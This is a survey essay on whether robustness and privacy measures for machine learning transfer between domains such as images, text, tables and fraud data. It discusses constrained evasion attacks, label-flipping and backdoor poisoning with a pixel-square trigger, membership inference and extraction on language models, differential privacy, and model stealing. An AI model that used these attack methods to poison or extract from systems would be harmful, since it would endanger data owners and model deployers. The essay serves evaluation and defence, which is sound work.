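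Distance also depends on units. For example, a classifier might label an object "long" if g(x) = x − 5 is positive, where x is the object's length in metres. For an object of 7 metres, the distance to the boundary is 2. In millimetres, the same classifier is g(x) = x − 5,000 and the same object has x = 7,000, so the distance is 2,000, even though the classifier is no more secure.

This problem is easy to miss with images because every pixel has the same scale, whereas a loan application may combine dollars, years and numbers of accounts. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data. This removes the units but makes the distance depend on the data set. A distance of 2 metres becomes 0.5 if lengths in the data have a standard deviation of 4 metres, but 4 if the standard deviation is half a metre. Standard deviation also measures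 only how much a feature such as income varies between applicants, not how easily an applicant could fake it.

### Changes that keep meaning, validity or function

For text and malware, the size of a change is not a reliable measure of whether the attack still works. With text, the natural distance is the number of words or characters changed. Adding "not" changes one word and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. The problem is more severe with malware, where changing one byte of an instruction may crash the program, but appending thousands of unused bytes may leave it working perfectly.

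Tables of data have rules about which values can appear together. *TabularBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark for deep learning on tables, describes these relationships between features as a significant challenge. Attacks designed for tables often ignored them, though some handled categorical features.

Two approaches are meant to let one general attack algorithm work across domains by taking each domain's rules as input. In the constrained feature-space approach, the algorithm alters the numbers that the model receives. The rules may bar changes to some features, limit others to certain values, or require some features to be consistent with others. In the problem-space approach, the algorithm alters the object itself, such as an email or a program, by choosing from a list of permitted edits. It checks that the object still serves its purpose, then passes it through the system's normal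 software to see how the model responds.

The problem-space approach gives better evidence because it ends with an object that an attacker could actually use. Calculations on features alone can mislead, as Kloft and Laskov's web requests showed. However, someone has to write the edits and the check for each kind of object. The feature-space approach needs less work, but it still has to be adapted to the domain. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) offers an attack pipeline meant for any tabular data set, from credit risk to insurance, but states that such attacks need domain-specific constraints and realistic feasibility checks.

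### An experiment with loans and payments

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show in *FraudBench* how much the rules matter. They attacked models trained on four financial data sets: loans from the company Lending Club, online payments, simulated card payments, and real card payments with anonymised features. The main attack repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the model's error. It could move each processed feature by at most 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features.

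One rule for the loans is the standard repayment formula:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

Here L is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332. If an attack raises the loan to $11,000 but doesn't change the instalment, the record is impossible, and a bank's software could reject it before it reaches the model. To make the record valid, the attack must also raise the instalment to about $365.

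The researchers compared three ways of handling such rules. The first ran the attack without rules and discarded invalid records afterwards. The second repaired each record after every step of the attack. The third also locked the fields that a real attacker could not change, such as those from a credit bureau. The table gives the number of valid records that changed a neural network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

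| Data set | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Records repaired and fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

If a tester had only discarded invalid records, the loan model would have seemed almost impossible to fool, because the attack rarely produced valid loans. Locking fields removed most of the successful attacks on online payments, because the model relied heavily on fields the attacker could not control. For loans, locking fields increased the number of successful attacks, probably because it stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair step, which fixed only the instalment, had let it break. The anonymised card data had no usable rules, so discarding invalid records made no difference.

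Robust accuracy would have been a poor measure for this experiment. Only 0.17% of the anonymised card payments were fraudulent, so a model that approves every payment has a robust accuracy of 99.83% at any budget. Zeng and colleagues instead used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments and has a maximum of 1. On online payments, the attack without rules cut the score from 0.433 to 0.075. Discarding the invalid records brought it back to 0.433.

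The test's weak point is its attack budget, which is too small to change a card's type. The data represents card type as a set of columns, with 1 for the actual type and 0 for the others. A budget of 0.1 can lower the 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1, so the repair step always restores the original type. The test therefore doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who uses a different kind of card. The researchers call their budget a first-order stress test and suggest basing future budgets on money. Apruzzese and colleagues also want threat models to include costs. Money is probably the best unit to use across domains, although someone would still have to estimate what each change costs a criminal.

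In the same experiment, the ranking of algorithms did not always carry over from one data set to another, even though all four came from finance. The researchers used an attack that needs only the model's outputs to compare a neural network, XGBoost (which builds many small decision trees in sequence) and an ensemble that averages these two with logistic regression. Without rules, XGBoost kept the highest score on three of the data sets, followed by the ensemble and then the neural network. On the fourth, online payments, the order was reversed.

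It was not certain on a single data set either. XGBoost kept a score of 0.774 on the anonymised card payments under that attack, but only 0.002 under another, HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump normally looks for the smallest successful change instead of keeping to a fixed limit, which may explain part of the gap. Zeng and colleagues also ran it on too few combinations to rank the models. Discarding invalid records changed the order again and put XGBoost first on online payments. This ranking is weak evidence about security, because with most of the attacks removed it mainly reflects how well the models do in ordinary use.

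*TabularBench* compared ways of adding artificial training data and similarly found that none was best for both ordinary and robust performance on every task.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about these measures comes from images. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% concerned computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. Security conferences probably have more interest in malware and fraud than general machine learning conferences do, so the wider literature may well have focused even more on images.

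The standard measures of resistance to manipulated data suit neural networks that process images. Pixels share a scale, almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image, and an attacker can use the network's gradients to decide how to change the input. XGBoost uses decision trees, which have no gradients, so the main attack in *FraudBench* does not work on it.

The balance has shifted somewhat since then. Researchers now have benchmarks for tabular data in general and financial fraud in particular, and recent comparisons of poisoning include tree-based methods and network traffic. But images still dominate, as they do in the database behind FRAME. In the literature review for the doctoral thesis *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, Paracha (2025) also found that researchers still study poisoning mainly on images. None of these works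 repeats the count of conference papers, so it is hard to say how far the proportions have moved.

### One test for pictures and sound

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Using elementary disturbances for testing of machine learning models*, Hast and Lindevall (2020) built one test for any classifier and applied it to two kinds of data. They wanted to know whether simple disturbances could predict how a model would perform under more realistic ones.

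Their program sets aside the inputs that the model already gets wrong and turns each remaining input, whether picture or sound, into a list of numbers. It then applies a disturbance, such as setting random numbers to 0 or making all of them larger, and increases it until the model errs. The model's score for that disturbance is the average level at which this happens. This is a version of the smallest successful change, but the program follows a fixed recipe instead of searching for the model's weakest spot, so it measures resistance to noise more than resistance to an attacker.

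They ran the test on 267 networks trained to classify small photographs and 480 trained to classify city sounds. They also measured each network's accuracy under realistic disturbances, such as a fish-eye lens effect and coloured boxes for the photographs, and heavy compression for the sounds.

The program ran without trouble on both sound and photograph data, but a high score did not predict the same thing for each. Tolerating more lightening or darkening of the data tended to go with better performance under the realistic disturbances for sound networks, but with worse performance for photograph networks. A buyer who relied on the sound results to choose a photograph network with a high score would therefore have chosen badly.

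The breaking points did contain some useful information. For photographs with shifted colours, using them alongside ordinary test accuracy reduced the error in predicting a network's performance by about 15%. When Hast and Lindevall pooled pictures and sounds in one prediction formula, leaving out the breaking points made the average error about four times as large. That difference probably overstates their value, because they may simply have distinguished pictures from sounds.

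The breaking points did not help in choosing the better of two models, and ordinary accuracy alone did slightly better. The prediction formula also had to be fitted using the realistic disturbances it was meant to predict, which the paper acknowledges defeats the purpose of a general test. All the networks were of one broad type and performed similarly, so a more varied collection might give a different result. Still, the study is a useful warning that even if a program can be used in any domain, whether a higher score is better or worse can depend on the domain.

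### Two measures of poisoning

Attackers who poison training data may want to make a model worse in general or to control what it does in particular cases. The loss of overall accuracy measures the general damage. It is the accuracy of a model trained on clean data minus that of one trained on poisoned data. The attack success rate measures the attacker's control. It is the share of the attacker's chosen targets on which the poisoned model gives the answer the attacker wants.

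Both are percentages, so they avoid the problem with units that affects distance. The budget is also a percentage, usually the share of training examples that the attacker alters. Altering the same share takes different amounts of effort in different domains, but using a percentage at least lets researchers compare results from many data sets.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, applied both measures to two linear methods, logistic regression and the support vector machine, and to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The data were handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with 8,000 training images of each.

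In one attack, the researchers gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. In the other, known as a backdoor, they stamped a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner of the same percentages of images and labeled all the stamped images as one class. The backdoor succeeds if the trained model assigns other images with the square to that class. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy across the three poisoning rates and the range of backdoor success.

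| Algorithm | Accuracy lost to wrong labels, digits (points) | Accuracy lost to wrong labels, clothing (points) | Backdoor success, both data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.1 | 5.0 | 96.7–98.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 5.0 | 6.6 | 99.3–99.6% |
| Random forest | 0.8 | 0.7 | 99.2–100% |

The random forest does far better than the other algorithms on the first measure but is no safer on the second. The backdoor lowered the three algorithms' accuracy on normal images by at most 3.3 points, and usually by less than 1, so someone watching only overall accuracy would probably have missed it. Its success rate was almost 100% in every case, so it is of little use for ranking the algorithms. The two linear methods rank in a different order on digits than on clothing, but the gaps are small and come from a single random seed.

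### Do rankings of algorithms hold?

The random forest's resistance to wrong labels seems to carry over to network security. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tested four algorithms on three collections of traffic from internet-connected devices. A random forest and gradient boosting, another method based on many trees, were the most stable under wrong labels. Logistic regression and a neural network were the least stable, losing up to 40% of their accuracy.

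Paracha's thesis compares six algorithms on four more data sets for detecting intrusions and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Paracha flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels and measured the damage with a score called the adversarial success rate, where lower is better. The support vector machine and naive Bayes have identical scores in all 20 combinations of data set and poisoning rate. Two such different methods are very unlikely to agree that closely, so the scores for at least one of them are probably wrong. The table omits both and shows the other four algorithms' scores at 15% poisoning.

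| Algorithm | BotDroid | UNSW-NB15 | CTU-13 | CIC-IDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Perceptron (a simple neural network) | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Single decision tree | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The random forest has the best score, or is within 0.02 of it, on every data set. The single tree is always last or second to last. The perceptron's rank varies between data sets, and on UNSW-NB15 its score drops to 0.08 at 25% poisoning, which suggests that some of these figures are noisy.

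Across the three studies, forests did well on nine data sets from two domains, which is decent evidence that this part of the ranking holds when an attacker flips labels at random. A plausible reason is that scattered wrong labels cause different trees to err on different inputs, so the other trees can outvote them, whereas a single tree has no such protection.

The ranking changes completely when the attacker has one particular target. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of this kind, using 30 public data sets on subjects as different as spam, credit, pulsars and wine. The attacker replaces one to five of at most 2,400 rows with exact copies of a target row that carry the wrong label. The attack succeeds if the model then gets the target wrong.

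Two of the five algorithms, TabICL and TabPFN, are tabular foundation models. Their developers train them in advance, mostly on artificial tables. The models then predict from the labeled rows supplied with each question, without further training. CatBoost builds decision trees in sequence. The table gives the average attack success rate over the 30 data sets.

| Algorithm | One planted row | Three planted rows | Five planted rows |
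|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| TabICL | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The random forest goes from the most resistant algorithm to the least because of its settings. Each of its 100 trees is trained on a random resample of the data, which includes any given row about 63% of the time. A tree trained on the planted copy keeps splitting until it separates that row from rows with other labels, so it gives the target the copy's label. About 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the wrong label. With one planted row, every target still classified correctly had a genuine duplicate in the data with the correct label.

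Logistic regression has a single flat boundary that depends on all the rows, so one bad row hardly moves it. It also performed worst of the five on unmanipulated data, and resisting an attack is less impressive in a model that fits the data less closely.

With one planted row, the three conventionally trained algorithms ranked in the same order on all 30 data sets, apart from ties between the random forest and CatBoost on four of them. The order in the middle of the full list was much less stable. CatBoost and TabICL have almost the same average, but on a data set about pulsars the attack succeeded on 59% of CatBoost's targets and none of TabICL's. On a set of speech sounds, it succeeded on 23% of CatBoost's and 98% of TabICL's. Ranking the 30 data sets by how often the attack worked gave nearly unrelated lists for the two algorithms, with a correlation of 0.10, where 1 means the same order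 and 0 means no relation.

The study is a limited guide to algorithms in general. Alparslan chose data sets on which the two foundation models performed well, used only numerical features and two classes, and left every algorithm at its default settings. A forest whose trees had to keep at least ten rows in each final group would probably resist a single planted copy much better. The ranking therefore applies to algorithms with particular settings, under a particular kind of attack.

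For someone choosing software, the attacker's aim may matter more than the domain. A bank worried about careless or random errors in its records has good reason to consider a random forest. If the bank is worried about an employee who can enter past cases and then submit his own loan application, a random forest with default settings would be the worst choice of the five.

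## Do measures of data leakage carry over between domains?

A model can reveal information about its training data without anyone altering an input, so a test for leakage doesn't need to define a "small change". The need for that definition makes measures of evasion hard to move between domains. The most common leakage test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis.

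### Membership inference as a measuring instrument

The test has the same steps for any kind of record. The tester trains a model on half of a data set, then runs an attack on records from both halves. The attack gives each record a score and labels it a member of the training set if the score is above a threshold. The tester knows which records were used for training, so she can calculate the true positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members.

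Researchers used to report the attack's average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that this average is the wrong measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is useless.

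A real attack that uses only the model's loss on a record had a similar problem. Loss is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. Training reduces the loss on training records, so the attack predicts that records with low loss are members. Against a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, its most confident predictions of membership. On the 1% with the highest loss, which it predicted were not members, it was right every time. The attack can therefore identify images that were not in the training data, but attackers rarely want that information.

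Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. The loss attack's TPR at that FPR is zero. Their results for a much stronger attack show that the choice of measure also affects comparisons between domains.

| Training data | Average accuracy | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 82.6% | 27.6% |
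| WikiText-103 (text) | 65.6% | 1.4% |

The text model appears slightly leakier than the CIFAR-10 model when measured by the attack's average accuracy, but at a low false positive rate, the attack identifies only a sixth as many of the text model's training records.

The TPR and FPR are both percentages of records, and neither depends on how many of the attacker's candidates are members. This makes them easier to carry over between domains than most measures of evasion, but the same rates can still represent different levels of danger. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1%. If half of the candidates are members, about 99% of the attack's positive guesses are right. If only one candidate in a thousand is a member, about 8% are right. An attacker checking a short list of likely patients is closer to the first case, and one working through a phone book is closer to the second.

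### The likelihood ratio attack and its cost

The stronger attack in the table is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues designed to account for some records being easier to predict than others. A clear photograph of a horse will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. LiRA therefore compares the model's behaviour on each record with that of reference models, which the attacker trains in the same way on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.

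The attacker takes the probability p that each reference model assigns to the record's correct answer and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the values from models trained on the record and another to the values from the other models, then calculates how much more likely the target model's value is under the first curve than under the second.

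For example, suppose the converted values for an unusual photograph average 4 with the photograph in the training data and 1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's value is 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 97%, the ratio is e³, or about 20 to 1 in favour of membership. For an easy photograph whose averages are 4 and 3.5, the same value of 3.5 gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is no evidence of membership.

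The drawback is the computation needed to train so many models. Carlini and colleagues used 64 reference models for ImageNet and 256 for the other data sets. A CIFAR-10 model took them six minutes to train, so training 256 takes about a day, though the attacker can reuse the same models for every record. Language models need much more computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, which is still small for a language model.

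They mostly reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5. When they trained each model in the usual way, with one pass through a data set suited to its size, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7. Ten passes raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. How much a language model leaks therefore depends heavily on how its developers train it, so a single figure for "text" would mean little. The AUC is also the kind of average that Carlini and colleagues criticise, because a low value can hide a few badly exposed records.

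### Predicting leakage from a model's own losses

A measure that took less computation and worked in every domain would be very useful to developers, who may want to check dozens of candidate models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes one and tests how well it transfers between domains. It needs only the target model's losses on its training data and on held-out data, so a developer can calculate it but an outsider usually can't.

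The idea is that training moves hard examples from high loss to low loss. Held-out losses therefore have a long upper tail that training losses lack. The training examples missing from this tail are largely the ones that LiRA can identify. To count them, the researchers find the loss that only 0.1% of training examples exceed and calculate the share of held-out examples above it. They call this share the LOSS TNR because it is the true negative rate of the simple loss attack. They then fit a line through zero to predict LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from the LOSS TNR.

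They tested this on 37 combinations of 10 image architectures and 4 image data sets. The typical error (root mean square error, or RMSE) was 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points of TPR. The error was 0.046 when the predictor was an attack that needs only two reference models, and 0.086 when it was the gap between training and test accuracy, a traditional warning sign. Running LiRA with 64 reference models took a median of 20.6 hours on a powerful graphics processor, while computing the new statistic took a median of three seconds.

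To see whether the line holds elsewhere, the researchers fitted it on some models and applied it to others.

| Models used to test the line | RMSE |
|---|---|
| The same image models used to fit it | 0.036 |
| Image architectures left out of the fit | 0.038 |
| Image data sets left out of the fit | 0.064 |
| Models for text and tables, with the line fitted on images | 0.098 |

The last row covers seven data sets. Two are text classification tasks (film reviews and news articles), three are tabular classification tasks (census records, Texas hospital stays and shopping records), and two are tabular regression tasks, where the model predicts a number (Californian house prices and bicycle hire). The error for these tasks is nearly 10 percentage points, more than two and a half times the corresponding error within images (0.037). An error of that size is serious because the best attacks often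 identify fewer than 30% of members.

Dodd and colleagues describe the same line as valid for these tasks, which seems generous, although they also recommend refitting it for each family of tasks. The line tended to overestimate leakage, which they reasonably regard as the safer error for an audit. But an overestimate could lead a developer who had to stay under a fixed limit to reject an acceptable model.

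The model rankings were much more accurate than the predicted values. Within each of the four image data sets, ranking architectures by the statistic gave nearly the same order as ranking them by LiRA, with correlations between 0.915 and 0.950. A developer who only wants the least leaky of several image models doesn't need the line. The paper doesn't report these rankings for text or tabular data.

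Language models need a different statistic. Large text collections are repetitive, so a model can often predict a passage well from similar ones, and training on that passage makes little difference. The loss distributions for training and held-out text then have almost the same shape, with no missing tail to count. They differ only by a slight overall shift, which the AUC of the simple loss attack captures. Across five sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, this AUC predicted LiRA's TPR with an error of 0.018, although five models are few for fitting a line.

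The researchers also tested eight models from another family, Pythia, replacing LiRA with an attack that needs less compute. The AUC predicted that attack's success with an error of 0.024, compared with 0.055 for the LOSS TNR.

Dodd and colleagues suggest choosing between the AUC and the LOSS TNR by the shape of the losses instead of the type of data. A number s measures how far the held-out losses are from a bell curve with the same spread as the training losses. It was between 0.047 and 0.068 for the GPT-2 models and between 0.35 and 0.89 for the image models. They recommend the AUC when s is 0.5 or less and the LOSS TNR otherwise. On 83 models, including some trained with a privacy defence, this rule had an error of 0.060, compared with 0.074 for always using the LOSS TNR and 0.078 for always using the AUC.

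The same procedure works for photographs and text, even though it leads to different statistics with different conversion lines. The conversion also depends on the strength of the attack. For images, the researchers estimate a slope of 0.748 for LiRA with 128 reference models and 0.875 with 256. A LOSS TNR of 20% would then mean a TPR of 15% for the first attack and 17.5% for the second.

### Differential privacy

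All the measures so far apply to a trained model and a known attack. Differential privacy is a property of the learning algorithm, and it limits what any attack can reveal. It is the strongest example of a domain-independent measure of security.

The definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A learning algorithm A that includes some randomness could produce many different models from either. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the standard condition, which must hold for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

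P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In differential privacy, ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Designers usually meet this condition by adding random noise during training, and a smaller ε requires more noise. The definition is the same whether the records are photographs, sentences or bank transactions. It also covers every possible data set, whereas a linear support vector machine's resistance to poisoning can fail on some data sets.

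The limit on membership inference follows in a few steps. Let D contain the record that interests the attacker, and let D′ be the same data without it. Whatever method the attacker uses, some possible models would lead to the answer "member". Let S be the set of those models. The TPR is the probability that training on D produces a model in S, and the FPR is the probability that training on D′ does. Substituting these into the definition gives:

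TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The attacker may have unlimited computing power and may know every other record. Swapping D and D′, and letting S be the models that lead to the answer "not a member", gives a second limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives both limits in terms of false alarms and missed detections. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) adds that, conversely, an algorithm that satisfies these limits for every possible test is differentially private. ε can therefore be read directly as a limit on membership inference in any domain.

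With ε = 1, δ = 0 and an FPR of 0.001, the TPR is at most 2.718 × 0.001, so an attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members, compared with 0.1% by guessing. The table gives the limit for other values of ε.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with δ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the first limit is 298%, which rules out nothing, so the 99.97% comes from the second. Values of this size are common in machine learning because the noise needed for smaller ones reduces accuracy so much. Even at ε = 8, a differentially private model cited by Cyffers reached only 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best ordinary models reach about 90%. Known attacks usually do much worse than the limit allows, so ε = 8 may still give useful protection in practice, but the evidence for that protection comes from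 tests of particular attacks rather than from the guarantee.

The limit also lets testers calculate a minimum ε from an attack's results. On CIFAR-10, LiRA had a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. The ratio is 84, so with δ = 0 the algorithm's ε is at least ln 84, or about 4.4. The corresponding values are 5.6 for CIFAR-100 and 2.6 for WikiText-103, ignoring sampling error. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programs that generate networks, where the protected record is a single link. Testers can therefore measure leakage from photographs, text and networks in the same unit. However, these figures are only lower limits on ε, and a better attack could raise any of them.

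Differential privacy also can't be used to rank most of the algorithms in everyday use. An algorithm that always produces the same model from the same data can't satisfy the definition unless it ignores the data. Ordinary logistic regression, for example, has no finite ε, however little it leaks in a particular case.

### What ε leaves to the domain

Using the definition requires deciding what counts as one record. Two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if they protect different units, as Near and Darais point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST draft, 2023; final version, Near et al., 2025).

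If a hospital trains a model with ε = 1 and treats each scan as a record, a patient with 20 scans is guaranteed only ε = 20, because removing all the scans means applying the definition 20 times. A bank with one record per customer could report the same ε = 1 and give its customers far more protection. Similarly, protecting one link in a social network is a much weaker guarantee than protecting a person with hundreds of links.

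The period a guarantee covers also matters, because the budgets for repeated uses of the same data add up. Cyffers reports that when Apple first used differential privacy, it advertised a budget of 1 but allowed 16 a day. Simple addition gives 112 after a week.

The reported ε also depends on whom the guarantee is meant to protect against. In federated learning, people keep their data on their own devices and send updates to a central server. If 10,000 people each add enough noise for ε = 8 against the server, the same algorithm and noise give an ε of about 0.08 against outsiders who see only the combined result.

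Even when these choices match, the same ε can have different practical effects. In a survey technique from 1965, a person who is asked a sensitive yes-or-no question flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails lets a second flip decide the answer. The reported answer is true 75% of the time, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Cyffers applies the same ε to a choice among 3,790 emoji, and the reported emoji is then wrong 99.92% of the time. Reporting the true emoji 75% of the time would require an ε of about 9.3. An ε that looks far too high for a yes-or-no question can still leave real doubt about an answer with thousands of possibilities.

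This makes it hard to name an acceptable ε. Cyffers defends differential privacy against this criticism, arguing that any sound measure of privacy has to be interpreted in context. People likewise use accuracy even though how much is good enough depends on the task. The defence is convincing, but it also implies that no regulator could set one limit for hospitals, banks and emoji keyboards, at least without first fixing the unit, the period and the attacker for each.

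### Reconstructing data and copying models

Membership inference does not measure every kind of leak. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 text samples that LiRA rated most likely to be in a model's training data, of which 713 really were, and tried to make the model reproduce them. For the most exposed of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to this kind of extraction, so testers concerned about models repeating private text have to measure that separately.

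Model inversion is an attempt to reconstruct training data, or typical examples of it, from a model. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, score it for image classifiers with military uses in mind. Their software reconstructs images for each class and calculates four percentages:

- how often a separate classifier assigns the reconstructions to the right class
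- how often captions written by another model reveal the class names
- how often that model matches groups of reconstructions to the right names
- how accurately a classifier fine-tuned on the reconstructions labels the original training data

The average of the four is the risk score. Below 55% counts as low risk and above 65% as high.

On a set of photographs with ten classes, the network VGG16 scored as high risk, MobileNetV2 as medium and ResNet50 as low. But VGG16 had the lowest result on the first percentage, so a different weighting could change the order. The cut-offs are also unlikely to suit other tasks. Random guessing gets the right class 10% of the time with ten classes and 50% with two, which would put a two-class model close to medium risk on the first percentage even if it had leaked nothing. The captions need images that a model can describe, and a table of blood test results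 has no obvious equivalent. The score also mostly reflects whether an attacker can learn what the classes are, which may matter to an army hiding its interest in certain vehicles but not to a hospital whose classes are public.

Model stealing is copying a model's behaviour. The attacker sends it inputs, records its answers, and trains a substitute on them. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, set out the three usual measures of success. For a target model f, a substitute g, and N test inputs x with true labels y:

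accuracy = (number of inputs with g(x) = y) / N

fidelity = (number of inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / N

The third, transferability, is how often an altered input that fools the substitute also fools the target.

A substitute model can have the same accuracy as its target but low fidelity. If each gets 8 out of 10 inputs right but they make their mistakes on different inputs, fidelity is only 60%. The formulas for both measures work for any classifier, but where one class dominates, fidelity has the same weakness as robust accuracy. A substitute for a good fraud detector could approve every payment and still have almost 100% fidelity.

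Results for different attacks are hard to compare because the attackers start with different advantages. Some have data from the same source as the target's training data, others have unrelated images, and some have no real data. The target may return only a label, or add a confidence score or an explanation. The attacker may or may not know the target's architecture, and the allowed number of queries varies widely. An attack that reaches 90% fidelity using the original data and full confidence scores may be less alarming than one that reaches 80% using only labels and no real data.

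Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a few explicitly defined their threat model. They had to infer most of the others from the experiments, and only a small fraction of the attacks were comparable with one another. They present their recommendations as a way to evaluate model stealing in any domain. Asking what the attacker knows, receives and uses makes sense for text or tables too, but almost half of the 97 papers they found on copying a model's behaviour concern image classifiers. They describe the work on other tasks as too scattered to support general conclusions about evaluation.

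## Can testing show that an algorithm is secure, or does that take a proof?

Tests of evasion, like tests of leakage, can miss weaknesses that a better attack would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The designer of a defence has to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to show that the defence fails.

### Claims that no evidence can refute

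Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that because no observation can show that a system is secure, no observation can refute the claim that it is insecure. Someone who predicts that a thief will guess a short password can always say that it hasn't happened yet. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the prediction.

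Claims that a measure is necessary for security also cannot be refuted. To refute "every secure password has at least 12 characters", a critic would have to find a shorter password and know that it was secure. But a single successful attack can refute a claim that a measure is sufficient. Evidence can therefore add precautions to a list but never remove one. Herley cites a calculation that a user with 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits to follow the advice to have a different password for each.

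One reply is to replace "secure" with a list of goals that a tester can check. Herley agrees that this makes the claim testable, but an attacker may still do harm in a way the goals do not cover. Another reply is to prove security mathematically. Herley accepts that a proof can show that a measure is sufficient against a specified attacker, but the description of the attacker is an assumption that the proof does not establish.

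A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objects that security is a matter of degree and depends on who is attacking. Herley's paper anticipates this objection. If people who adopt a measure suffer as many attacks as people who don't, its supporters can say that attackers haven't yet bothered to exploit the weakness it addresses. Their claim is testable only if they state in advance under what conditions the measure should make a visible difference. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes, more optimistically, that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This fairly describes how research on image classifiers has progressed, but it gives a buyer no way to know how many counterexamples remain to be found.

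Herley's argument applies most directly to broad statements such as "this model is insecure". One better attack can refute a narrower statement, such as "this model keeps 60% accuracy on these 1,000 images if no pixel changes by more than 0.03", and a proof can sometimes establish it. The narrower statement is testable because it leaves out the future and the motives of real attackers, but this also makes it less useful for predicting what will happen to the model in use.

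### Defences that passed their own tests

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine image-classifier defences from a leading machine learning conference. The papers proposing these defences claimed that they would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model except the outcome of any random choices it made in use.

Most strong attacks on neural networks use the gradient to decide how to change the input. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless, which the researchers call obfuscation. Some inserted a processing step that has no useful gradient, some altered each input at random, and some used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large. These methods can stop a standard attack without making the model harder to fool.

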